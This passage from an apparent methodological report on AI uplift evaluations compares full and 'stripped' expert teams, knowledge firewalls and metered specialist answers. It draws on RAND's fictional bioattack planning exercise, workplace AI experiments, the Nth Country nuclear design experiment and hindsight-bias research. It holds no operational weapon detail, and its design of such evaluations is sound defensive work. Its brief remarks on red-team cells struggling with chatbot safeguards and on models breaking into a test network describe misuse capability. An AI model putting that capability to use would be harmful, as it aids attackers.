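However, the study had only 78 employees, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*. If they were divided equally into three groups, each with and without AI, there were about 13 people in each of the six conditions. A simple comparison of two conditions that size has a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations either way, so the "statistically indistinguishable" outlines could have differed quite a lot in quality. The technology staff's weaker articles are better evidence because that difference was large enough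 to detect, though differences detected in small samples tend to be overestimates. An evaluator who repeats the design should compare the near and distant groups directly. If each is compared only with the specialists, one may differ significantly and the other may not, even though the two groups are almost the same.

*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. The researchers who took part found AI most helpful where they knew least. While 80% were highly confident in their main field, only 27% were in their second field, where AI taught them the most. One participant learned little new about operations management, her main field, but said AI was educating her in labour economics.

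Both findings can be true, because the interdisciplinary researchers described how helpful AI felt, whereas the IG study measured the quality of the work. A software developer at IG might have found the tool very helpful while making the article worse. The researchers also already knew something about their second field, so they were more like IG's marketing staff than its developers.

The evaluator should therefore record what a stripped team does know and how close that knowledge is to software, as well as noting that the team has no software knowledge. If the attacker's background is uncertain, recruiting teams at two distances from software is worthwhile, because a low uplift among field botanists may not hold for crop modellers. The difference between outlines and articles also matters, because an exercise that ends with a written plan may suggest that AI has replaced the specialist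 even when the same team would have failed to build what it planned.

### Who takes the specialist's place

If nobody replaces the engineer, the team is also short of labour, and some of what looks like software help from AI may only make up for that. Replacing the engineer with another plant scientist keeps the team the same size. The extra plant science expertise probably adds little to a team that already has two plant scientists.

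Leaving the place empty makes sense if the imitated attacker is short of people. The scores are then a fair measure of that attacker, but the difference from a full team's scores reflects missing labour as well as missing expertise. An evaluator who wants to separate the two has to run both a smaller stripped team and a full-size one.

An experiment at Procter & Gamble shows what happens when a design changes both at once. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, asked staff to develop product ideas for their own business units during a one-day online workshop. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 791 participants, who produced 550 solutions. It gives the quality of those solutions in standard deviations above the average for individuals without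 AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.245 | 0.373 + 0.019 = 0.392 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0.373 |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. If we treat the pairs as full teams and the individuals as stripped teams, the expertise gap is 0.245 and AI filled 152% of it (0.373 / 0.245), which suggests that AI more than replaced the missing colleague.

That percentage is very imprecise. The gap has a standard error of 0.120, so its true size could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.48. At 0.48, the same uplift would fill 78% of the gap, and at 0.01 it would be more than thirty times the gap. Adjusting for participants' seniority, experience and other characteristics changes the estimate to 121%.

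Field-specific uplift is the individuals' gain minus the pairs' gain, or 0.373 − (0.392 − 0.245) = 0.226. The journal version makes a similar subtraction and links about 60% of the individuals' gain to AI doing what a colleague would have done, but describes the split as indicative rather than causal. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference, so chance alone could explain it.

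The design's main limitation for our purpose is that every pair added both a second field and a second person. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the second field or the second person produced the 0.245. More participants would make these estimates more precise but would not fix this. The journal version discusses the results partly in terms of headcount, counting the AI as an extra teammate.

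Testing same-function pairs without AI would separate the effect of having a colleague from the effect of that colleague's different field. If pairs of R&D staff had scored 0.20, having any colleague would have accounted for most of the gap, and the colleague's different field for only 0.045. If they had scored 0.05, the different field would have accounted for most of it. Estimating how much of the remaining gap AI fills would also require testing same-function pairs with AI.

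Among staff who did not regularly develop new products, pairs without AI scored only 0.023 above individuals, compared with 0.309 among staff who did. A second person should have helped both groups somewhat, so adding people may not raise scores much by itself. But the smaller figure has a standard error of 0.228, so the true gain could have been as large as the other group's.

The evidence that AI helped people work outside their own function is better. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Headcount cannot explain this, since the comparison involves only individuals. However, the evaluators' ratings of how technical each idea was don't measure whether the technical part would work, and their feasibility ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. A plant scientist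 could mention sensors and control loops in a plan without having designed a controller that works.

Human colleagues may also have helped people choose between ideas in a way that AI did not. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the conditions with AI. As at IG, participants had difficulty judging what the AI had produced.

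### Equal skill with AI

Skill with AI can also be mistaken for expertise in the missing field, especially when that field is software. If full teams gain more from AI than stripped teams, it may be because their engineers know more about controllers or because they write better prompts.

Giving everyone the same system does not remove such differences. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people teaching themselves a technical subject to use either AI or traditional resources. AI raised performance on average, but some people gained more than others. An evaluator can first measure skill with AI on a task from a third field, such as planning a conference, then train everyone to a common minimum.

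Training can affect the result if only one arm receives it. At Procter & Gamble, the participants with AI had an hour's instruction in using it for consumer-goods tasks before the comparison, and the others did not. The measured effect of AI therefore includes anything useful the AI group learned in that hour. Only 38% of that group used the prompts the researchers recommended, and the rest did equally well, so the prompts probably made little difference.

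Wiles and colleagues handled this better by giving both arms 15 to 20 minutes of training. Consultants with AI learned to prompt ChatGPT for technical problems, while the others learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. A stripped-team exercise should also give both arms equal training time, but with different content. Plant scientists who learn about Stack Overflow from the evaluator gain software knowledge that the attacker might lack, so general lessons in searching the web would be safer.

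### Assigning teams at random

Two draws decide each plant science group's extra member and its access to AI. The evaluator should first sort the groups by their scores for plant science and skill with AI, then make the draws within sets of similar groups. Wiles and colleagues similarly balanced their two arms by role, education, coding skill and experience of coding with ChatGPT, among other things.

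Letting people choose their teams undoes much of this work. Plant scientists who volunteer to work with engineers are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't, and that advantage would be counted as part of the expertise gap. Staff availability can also bias the comparison. If the engineers are free only in June, the full teams may get better weather or a newer version of the AI.

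The evaluator also needs a rule for absences. At Procter & Gamble, when one member of a pair was absent, the researchers reassigned the other to work alone. A full greenhouse team whose engineer is absent should not be counted as an extra stripped team, because it is one person short. It is better to keep a few engineers on standby and assign them by the same draw.

Teams that give up cause a similar problem. In the BCG experiment, 167 consultants with AI submitted the coding task but only 133 without AI did, although the two arms started at equal size. If the weakest people without AI give up, the average for the rest is too high and the uplift looks too small. Wiles and colleagues checked for this and found their main results held. In a greenhouse exercise, the evaluator can avoid most of the problem by scoring every greenhouse as it stands at the end, including abandoned ones.

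### RAND's exercise

The closest precedent in security is an exercise that RAND ran in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 three-person cells that planned fictional biological attacks. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

Twelve of these were ordinary cells, three for each of four scenarios. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with AI experience, so they were roughly full teams. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. On average, the ordinary cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

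RAND added three cells with a different make-up to one of the scenarios. Their scores, with those of the ordinary cells in that scenario, were:

| Members of the cell | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, but little biology or AI | no cell | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| AI experience, but no biology or operations | no cell | no cell | 5.24 |

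The two cells in the middle row come closest to stripped teams, because they knew operations but not biology. Their scores were the lowest and third-lowest of all 15. These scores do not show whether AI could replace a biologist, because the exercise had no similar cell with only the internet. If such a cell had scored 1, the lowest possible mark, chatbot A would have raised the score by 1.12 points, but if it had scored 3, the chatbot would have lowered the score by 0.88 points. The uplift for these cells could therefore have been positive or negative. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much worse the cells would have done without AI.

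These cells had little experience with either biology or AI, so they may have done badly because they could not get useful answers from the chatbots. To separate the effects of these two gaps, RAND would have needed a cell with experience in operations and AI but none in biology.

With only one cell of each kind, how a team chose to spend its time can affect its separate marks for biology and operations as much as what its members knew. The middle-row cell with chatbot A scored 3.00 for operations, the same as the ordinary internet-only cell, but only 1.50 for biology, where the ordinary cell scored 4.25, as one would expect from a team that lacked only biology. But the ordinary cell with the same chatbot scored even lower for biology, at 1.25, perhaps because it concentrated on operations. The published marks for the other middle-row cell are inconsistent, because 3.00 for biology and 1.25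 for operations would give an overall score of 1.94 by RAND's formula, not 1.25.

The high score in the bottom row is also hard to interpret. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the exercise, notes that RAND added this cell partway through, after seeing other cells struggle with the chatbots' safeguards. It finished later than the rest. Four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the formal discussion that followed the initial scoring of the other plans. That discussion lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would lower this cell's score to about 4.7, still the highest in its scenario but no longer the highest of all 15, because an ordinary cell in another scenario scored 5.11.

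The score also wasn't evidence of what AI can do. RAND examined the chat logs, spoke to the members, and found that their success in biology came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature. They didn't rely on the chatbot for the central parts of their operational plan either. These outsiders were good at research and might have done just as well with only the internet. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were similarly strong. An evaluator should balance the arms for general research ability as well as for knowledge of the two fields, because one exceptional reader can change the result of a small study.

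Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to AI, and Walsh agreed. The scores fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weak because it comes largely from three unusual cells in a single scenario. These results are still a good reason to standardise the teams' skills before the exercise begins, which Mouton and colleagues recommend for future studies.

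### The missing four-arm study

No published exercise appears to have run all four arms on a threat that needs two fields. The existing studies each have some of the necessary parts:

| Exercise | Arms | AI system | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Full teams with and without AI, stripped teams with AI | Two unnamed chatbots, summer 2023 | No stripped teams without AI |
| BCG | Outsiders with and without AI, specialists without AI | GPT-4, spring 2024 | No specialists with AI |
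| Procter & Gamble | Pairs and individuals, each with and without AI | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, May to July 2024 | Pairs differed from individuals in both headcount and expertise |
| IG | Specialists and two groups of outsiders, each with and without AI | The company's own tool, in a study from 2025 | Small sample |

IG's design comes closest to the full comparison, with all four arms at two knowledge distances. Everyone worked alone, so headcount was the same throughout. But writing a web article is a harmless task that belongs mostly to one field. Unlike the plant scientists in the greenhouse, the developers did not bring half of the necessary expertise. The BCG tasks have the same limitation, since they required data science and made little use of what the consultants already knew.

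All the AI systems in these studies are old. RAND's chatbots are more than three years old, the BCG and Procter & Gamble experiments took place about two and a half years ago, and IG's tool is at least a year old. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the scores from these studies are a poor guide to what stripped teams could achieve today.

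The "wall" at IG might depend on the model, unlike the problems with headcount and missing arms. Candelon and Bojinov expect it to move as AI improves. The technology staff struggled partly because they spoiled drafts that were better than they realised. If a newer model's first draft needs no editing, distant outsiders could do well by leaving it alone, and a wall measured in 2025 would overstate how much protection knowledge distance gives. An AI-alone arm would help check this.

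## Limiting what experts may know and look up

The rules of a knowledge firewall should cover which documents experts open, whom they talk to and what reason they give for each decision, because an evaluator can check these. In the greenhouse exercise, nobody could tell whether the horticultural engineer had obeyed an instruction to ignore what she knows about programming.

### Building the firewall

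The evaluator starts with a written list of what the imitated attacker knows. The content comes from the knowledge profile, but the evaluator has to reword its descriptions as permissions. For example, the engineer can follow the rule "may connect a sensor by following the supplier's guide", but she would have to guess what "has basic electrical knowledge" allows her to do.

The list needs an approved set of sources alongside it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues summarise, describes such a set in detail. Participants without AI could use search engines, public databases, online textbooks and videos. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, since a stranger who answers a question is in effect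 an extra specialist. Filters on each device and on the network blocked AI models and the AI summaries in search results.

Such filters do not remove AI-written text from ordinary websites, a problem that *STREAM (ChemBio)* raises. Anthropic has dealt with it by allowing its comparison group only "2023 level online resources". A cut-off date keeps out most AI-written text, but it would also keep out the manual for a vent controller that went on sale in 2025. Allowing too few sources makes the AI look more useful than it is. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If the researchers had allowed only text, the arm without AI would have lost its best source.

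Separate rooms and accounts keep the group with AI apart from the group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an employee with AI who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues who are supposed to work without it. Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate spaces, issued laptops and phones that worked only during study hours, and forbade homework, but 4 of the 76 people without AI later reported using it occasionally. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without reporting it. A constrained expert must also lose access to her own past work, so the engineer needs a new account without her old programs and bookmarks. Her editor should also have code completion turned off.

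Some uses will still be doubtful, so the exercise needs a referee who knows both fields and has no stake in the result. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) sets out a similar role for tests in which hired testers attack a financial firm's live systems with its consent. Each test has a manager, independent of the firm's own team, who can invalidate it if someone compromises it or there are strong signs of foul play. The manager must warn the firm early enough for it to fix the problem. A referee should be able to do both, on grounds written down before scoring, because an evaluator who decides which teams to disqualify after seeing their scores can skew the result.

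The referee can also give knowledge away. If he questions the engineer only when she does something clever without a source, the team will learn that his questions mean she is right. He should therefore also question some ordinary and some bad decisions, always in the same words.

Finally, a log links every decision in the missing field to an approved source or an AI reply. The engineer fills it in as she works, before she knows whether the decision was a good one. Part of it might look like this:

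| Time | Decision | Source | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Read the humidity once a minute | Sensor supplier's guide | Allowed |
| 11:40 | Open the vents at 80% and close them at 70% | AI reply 14 | Allowed |
| 13:15 | Ignore a single odd reading | None | Refused until the team finds a source |
| 14:30 | Ask the AI how to "add hysteresis" | None | Reword as "the vents keep opening and closing" |

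The last entry is a question, which is logged because questions can convey knowledge. This one contains a term that a plant scientist would not know. A reader of the log can tell that an approved source contained an idea before the engineer used it, but not whether she would have noticed the idea without her training.

### Four ways to use the firewall

In the arrangement described so far, the expert pretends not to know things they do know. This remains a proposal, as no published study of AI uplift appears to have tried it. The closest existing practice is again in banking, where a firm sometimes uses its own staff as testers. The ECB framework calls these testers' knowledge of what the firm can detect "complicated to handle". It strongly encourages outside testers, requires special approval for internal ones, and recommends that at least one experienced outsider join them, rather than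 relying on internal testers to pretend. That is some reason to be wary of a design that depends on pretending.

A second option is to have the expert carry out the team's instructions literally. The plant scientists and the AI make every decision, and the engineer only types. This works until an instruction leaves something open. If the team says "open the vents at 80%", the engineer still has to choose when to close them. Asking the team about this would reveal that there is a decision to make. The evaluator therefore needs a list of defaults, such as using the same number for opening and closing, even where an engineer would never choose them. Support staff in the Nth Country Experiment worked roughly this way, but uplift studies do not seem to have adopted the method.

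Alternatively, the specialist can sit outside the team and answer a fixed number of questions. The evaluator can then express the AI's help as an equivalent number of specialist answers. Suppose stripped teams without AI average 3 points with no answers, 4 with five answers and 5 with ten. If stripped teams with AI average 4.5, the AI helps about as much as seven or eight answers from an engineer. A board can understand that figure without knowing the scoring scale, and the figure depends less on the scale than field-specific uplift does. But the estimate is imprecise. If each arm's average has a standard error of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 answers.

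Nobody appears to have measured AI help this way, though supervised help is common in security tests of banks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lets a firm's control team give testers a "leg-up", in the form of information or access, when they cannot reach the next stage of an attack and the supervising authority agrees. According to mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a leg-up makes up for advantages that a real attacker would have, such as more time, and the teams must document it. However, leg-ups are used to keep a test moving, and nobody converts them into a measure of what the testers lacked.

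*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot at Los Alamos, shows why the help experts give needs to be measured. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by improving a prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. On the first attempt, one of five people without AI and three of five with it completed the task. After the second, the totals were three without AI and four with it. The difference had halved, but with so few people we cannot tell whether the experts' help, the extra practice or chance was responsible. Because of the help they gave, the researchers warn against treating the completion rates as ground truth.

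The remaining variant uses people who are truly ignorant and places them inside the controlled boundary. Evaluators have run it several times. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial over 39 four-hour sessions, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Evaluators still have to define "ignorant". Half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields and qualified because they had no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques, so they lacked laboratory skill more than knowledge of biology. For a cross-domain exercise, the evaluator would keep the same boundary but recruit people with real skill in the held field.

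### The Nth Country Experiment as a study design

The Nth Country Experiment is still the fullest example of a limit on what experts may know and look up. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) and *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describe how Livermore ran it, although censors have removed most of the physics.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began part-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 for research unrelated to weapons. Dobson and colleagues describe them as typical of the physicists the laboratory hired, who arrived without training in the specialities that weapon design needs. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes further and says the laboratory chose them for their ignorance. That fits Selden's account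 of his job interview, in which he tried hard to recall all the nuclear physics he knew and thought it very strange that the interviewer did not mind how little it was.

They could read anything unclassified, as long as they could identify every source afterwards. They could also ask for calculations, experiments or literature searches, but each request had to be in writing and state the exact result they wanted. Support staff used only methods available in the open literature and volunteered nothing. Frank compared them to a New Englander who answers "yes" when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, and doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

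This rule protected the experiment but slowed it down. The physicists spent much of their time wording requests and interpreting the replies. Early on, they postponed some requests and dropped others because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior staff. They also could not defend their ideas to colleagues, as they could have in a real national programme. Embarrassment could also distort an exercise with metered answers. People may ask an AI questions they would be embarrassed to ask an engineer, so the exercise would overstate how many of the engineer's answers the AI is worth. Letting people question the engineer anonymously would help reduce this bias.

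The physicists held clearances because American law classifies most information about nuclear explosives, no matter who produces it. Their notes were secret as soon as they wrote them, even though they had read only public material. An evaluator whose team might produce something sensitive should arrange secure storage and permissions before the work begins.

The clearances also put the team in a laboratory full of weapon designers. Before the final test, Dobson and Selden therefore recorded what they had known at the start, which buildings they had entered and every remark that might have given something away. Dobson's wife had once worked at the laboratory as a chemistry technician. Selden had left when he heard a colleague begin to discuss a problem in the next office, and the colleague later told him that listening would probably have disqualified him. Another time, the team saw a secretary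 rush to collect the notices for a seminar and inferred that the seminar's subject mattered.

Dobson noted that none of the remarks would have counted as a possible leak if they had come from an outsider who knew nothing about weapons. They were informative because the team knew who was speaking. For the same reason, observers in an AI exercise should keep quiet, even about matters that seem trivial. A better procedure would also have recorded the team's prior knowledge on the first day, before anyone knew which parts would be useful.

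The task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". The rules defined this only as enough that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. In April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test and gave the team the results. Two of the laboratory's physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique using computer programs that the team never had. Dobson and colleagues attribute the published evaluation to the committee, which had also handled the team's requests, so the judges were less independent than they should have been.

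Livermore left engineering, manufacture, political obstacles and the production of nuclear material out of the exercise. It also let the physicists decide when they had finished. They chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it appealed to them, and believed they could have submitted the other much sooner. Eby and Germain objected that a government might care more about quick results. The time the team took is therefore a poor estimate of how long an attacker would need. It also includes a lot of paperwork. According to Frank's report, the team spent half a person-year out of three writing its final report, while according to the later report, documentation took almost half of the total.

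### What the experiment proved

*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) gives the popular reading of the Nth Country Experiment, that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) also reports a success, relying on articles based on interviews with the participants. Nautilus concludes that a lack of scientific know-how was not what held countries back.

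Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, disagrees, concluding that "we have no evidence that it was a success", though he does not claim that it was a failure. The uncensored parts of the summary report do not show that anyone except the team expected the design to work as planned. According to what remains of the critique, the laboratory's calculations differed from some of the team's figures, and confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted. The best evidence of success he could find was Dobson's recollection, decades later, of a vague remark by Frank. He also points out that designing a weapon on paper is a long way from building one.

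Documents released since then weaken part of this argument. Dobson and colleagues say that the experiment's success was an unclassified fact, and the National Security Archive has published a notice in which the State Department called the design workable. The laboratory evidently considered the experiment successful and told officials so at the time. But its reasons remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how good the design was. Censors have also withheld the list of publications the team used, so outsiders cannot check how easily another team could have found them.

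Wellerstein also suspects that three physics postdocs lacked the necessary combination of skills, and thinks more experienced physicists with some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better. But Dobson's first degree was in chemistry and Pipkorn's was in electrical engineering. Those degrees matter to anyone citing the experiment as evidence of what physicists can do alone, though they don't settle whether the team's design would have worked.

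### Clean-room software

Software companies use a similar separation when they want to copy what a program does without copying its code. Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, describes how companies made their own versions of the IBM personal computer's BIOS, the basic software that starts the machine. One team studied the original and wrote a complete technical specification of what it did. A second team wrote a new program from that specification. IBM had published the original code in a manual, so companies needed a way to show that their programmers had worked independently.

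LinuxInsider explains that a company documents the second team's lack of access to the original program and keeps the specifications the team used. These records are evidence of independent work even if the two programs turn out to be similar. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* adds that people should write the documentation as the work happens. If the second team needs more detail, it can ask in writing, and the first team can reply with a further specification.

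An AI exercise can use the same kind of record. Suppose the horticultural engineer's program looks like the work of an experienced engineer. The program alone doesn't show whether she used her own knowledge or got good advice from the AI. If the log includes the AI's full replies, with times, and each version of the program, a reviewer can see whether the advice came before the code.

The task description can also reveal knowledge that the specification withholds, so someone should vet it before the teams see it. It should state a goal, such as "Keep humid air from standing around the seedlings overnight", without giving away the solution, as "Close the vents at a lower humidity than the one that opens them" would. Hong and colleagues described their tasks only by high-level objectives, without protocols or definitions, and included irrelevant materials in the inventory so that it did not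 reveal what participants needed.

Clean rooms have an easier task than knowledge firewalls, though. They must keep the second team from copying the original code, but the team's members can be skilled programmers. A knowledge firewall must also keep out skill in the missing field, which file-access records cannot do. Clean rooms are also expensive. Reed Smith notes that a rigorous one takes two teams and often involves extensive documentation and legal oversight. A small AI exercise could reduce the cost by logging only decisions in the missing field.

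### Choosing between a firewall and a stripped team

The choice between a firewall and stripped teams depends partly on which specialists are scarce. If the evaluator cannot find enough plant scientists who lack software skills, perhaps because everyone with the right clearance has both, a firewall may be the only option. If engineers are scarce, stripped teams are better because they do not need any, although the full teams in the comparison still do. Metered answers use less engineering time. Giving ten teams ten answers each, at ten minutes an answer, takes about 17 hours, while putting an engineer on each team for two eight-hour days takes 160. But metered answers cannot replace the full teams, because an engineer on the team can also notice problems nobody asked about.

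Safety can rule out a stripped team. The Los Alamos researchers say that a task for novices must use no hazardous materials directly and that no probable mistake should create any. If a task does not meet both conditions, the evaluator should look for a harmless substitute. If there is none, a qualified person can do the dangerous part for every team in every arm, following each team's instructions literally. In the greenhouse, an electrician could connect the pumps to the mains from each team's diagram. She would have to refuse an unsafe diagram, and the log should record the refusal because the team learns from it that something is wrong.

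When the result depends on what people fail to notice, the participants have to actually lack the relevant knowledge. The referee can stop the engineer from adding a rule for faulty readings but cannot make her overlook the need for one. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI can replace an engineer should use stripped teams for the main estimate, with the same approved sources, separate rooms and logs. A few constrained experts can try the task first to find out where the AI's advice goes wrong and whether the rules are clear enough to follow.

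## How constrained experts leak knowledge, and how that biases the result

A knowledge firewall can keep an expert from opening a file, but she has to stop herself from using what she remembers. For fifty years, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, mostly by giving them information and then asking them to judge as if they had never received it. People often fail, at least in part. In an AI exercise, such failures can raise or lower the measured uplift, so an evaluator can't assume that a leaky firewall makes the estimate conservative.

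### Why an instruction to ignore knowledge fails

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence giving one of the four as the "true" outcome, which varied between groups. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

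In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and were told to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction removed only about 15% of the effect, and even that reduction could be due to chance. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high on average. The task in the third experiment is close to that of a constrained expert who asks herself what a plant scientist would do.

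Fischhoff also asked how relevant each detail in the passage was. Students who had read that the British won gave more weight to the fact that British officers learned caution after sharp reverses, and they did so even when told to ignore the victory. An engineer who recognises a fault may likewise mention only the two symptoms that matter, believing anyone would have picked those two.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. An online record lists three replications, two of which failed. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) concludes that the original has low replicability. But *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. This result matters most here because the second experiment is the one in which participants were told to ignore the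 outcome. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

Fischhoff's students had no financial reason to try hard. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, paid people to ignore what they knew. First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The best strategy was to disregard the actual figure, which the first group had never seen. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people fell short of this with a number w:

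guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction

A w of 0 means the person ignored the extra information completely, and a w of 1 means they acted as if everyone had it. If the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives a w of 0.4.

In one part of the study, 32 students earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer, and 13 of them also learned the right answer after every guess. Students with and without this feedback were biased towards the actual earnings. Feedback made no clear difference, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest improvement. In another part, students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Trading reduced the bias by about half, apparently because the less biased traders acted slightly more often and influenced the rest. An AI exercise has no such market,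 so the evaluator is left with payment and feedback, neither of which did much to reduce the bias in this study.

One of the company reports shows how the bias may arise. It mentioned that an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and earnings in 1980 rose by about that amount. The remark stands out only because it explains the 1980 rise, so someone who knows the 1980 figure may think that any reader would have allowed for the 30 cents. Similarly, a line about slow readings in a sensor manual looks like an obvious clue to an engineer because she already knows that slow readings cause the fault.

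### What jurors can and cannot disregard

Courts rely on this kind of instruction when a judge tells a jury to disregard something it has heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies covering 8,474 participants. The instruction did not effectively eliminate the influence of inadmissible evidence on verdicts, though jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes the analysis's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

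Sklansky (2013) thinks legal scholars have been too pessimistic about instructing jurors to disregard evidence. In the 33 studies Sklansky lists, the instruction sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. People cannot forget on command, but they may be able to leave a fact out of a decision. Sklansky also objects that some experiments compared instructed jurors with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which tests whether the instruction works perfectly, when a court only needs it to work well enough.

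This objection is a good one in law but weaker here. A constrained expert stands in for somebody who never had the knowledge, so an evaluator needs the comparison that Sklansky criticises. A firewall that works "well enough" for a court could also still distort an uplift estimate by a quarter, as the model below illustrates.

In one of the studies on Sklansky's list, mock jurors who discussed the case as a group changed their verdicts after being told to disregard police testimony, but their private beliefs about the defendant stayed the same. This suggests that a firewall's log and referee can change which decisions the engineer makes but have much less influence on what she believes about the fault, and that belief shapes her next question.

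More elaborate instructions may help a little. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested a four-part package in which jurors heard a lawyer question why the evidence had come up, received a substantive reason for disregarding it, promised in advance to disregard such evidence, and gave advice to future jurors. In an experiment with 624 people, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the judge's instruction alone as with the package added, but the difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The inadmissible evidence had not measurably raised convictions in the first place, so the package had little to correct. Evaluators can easily explain the reason for a firewall and ask experts to commit to it, but they should not rely on these steps.

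The jurors also had an easier job than a constrained expert. They had to set aside one fact they had just heard, while the engineer has to set aside years of training, much of which she could not write down.

### Knowledge that nobody can list

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Many articles had been written about it, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff.

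In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the articles left out. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would then be too long and have too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and could copy that frame without knowing why it mattered.

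The experts did not always know which details were important. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that followed this advice could not overcome the machining difficulties. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. If an evaluator had asked these experts what knowledge to forbid, they might have listed the equations, which builders could do without, and omitted the length of a wire.

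The laser case may overstate the problem. Some scientists held back details from their articles to stay ahead of competitors, so not everything missing was tacit. Collins also acknowledges that a new experimental field suited the argument unusually well. Programmers have written down far more of what they know, in manuals and tutorials. But the horticultural engineer still has habits that she would never log as decisions, such as changing one thing at a time and keeping a copy of the last program that worked. Together these habits could save a team a day, and a referee might not think to forbid either one.

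Even a complete list of barred facts might not prevent leaks. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, describe an earlier finding that people who learned the true values of some objects later misremembered their own estimates for other objects in the same domain. Those experiments concerned numerical estimates rather than practical work, but they suggest that barring ten facts about vent controllers would not stop those facts from influencing the engineer's judgment about an eleventh.

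### The routes by which knowledge leaks

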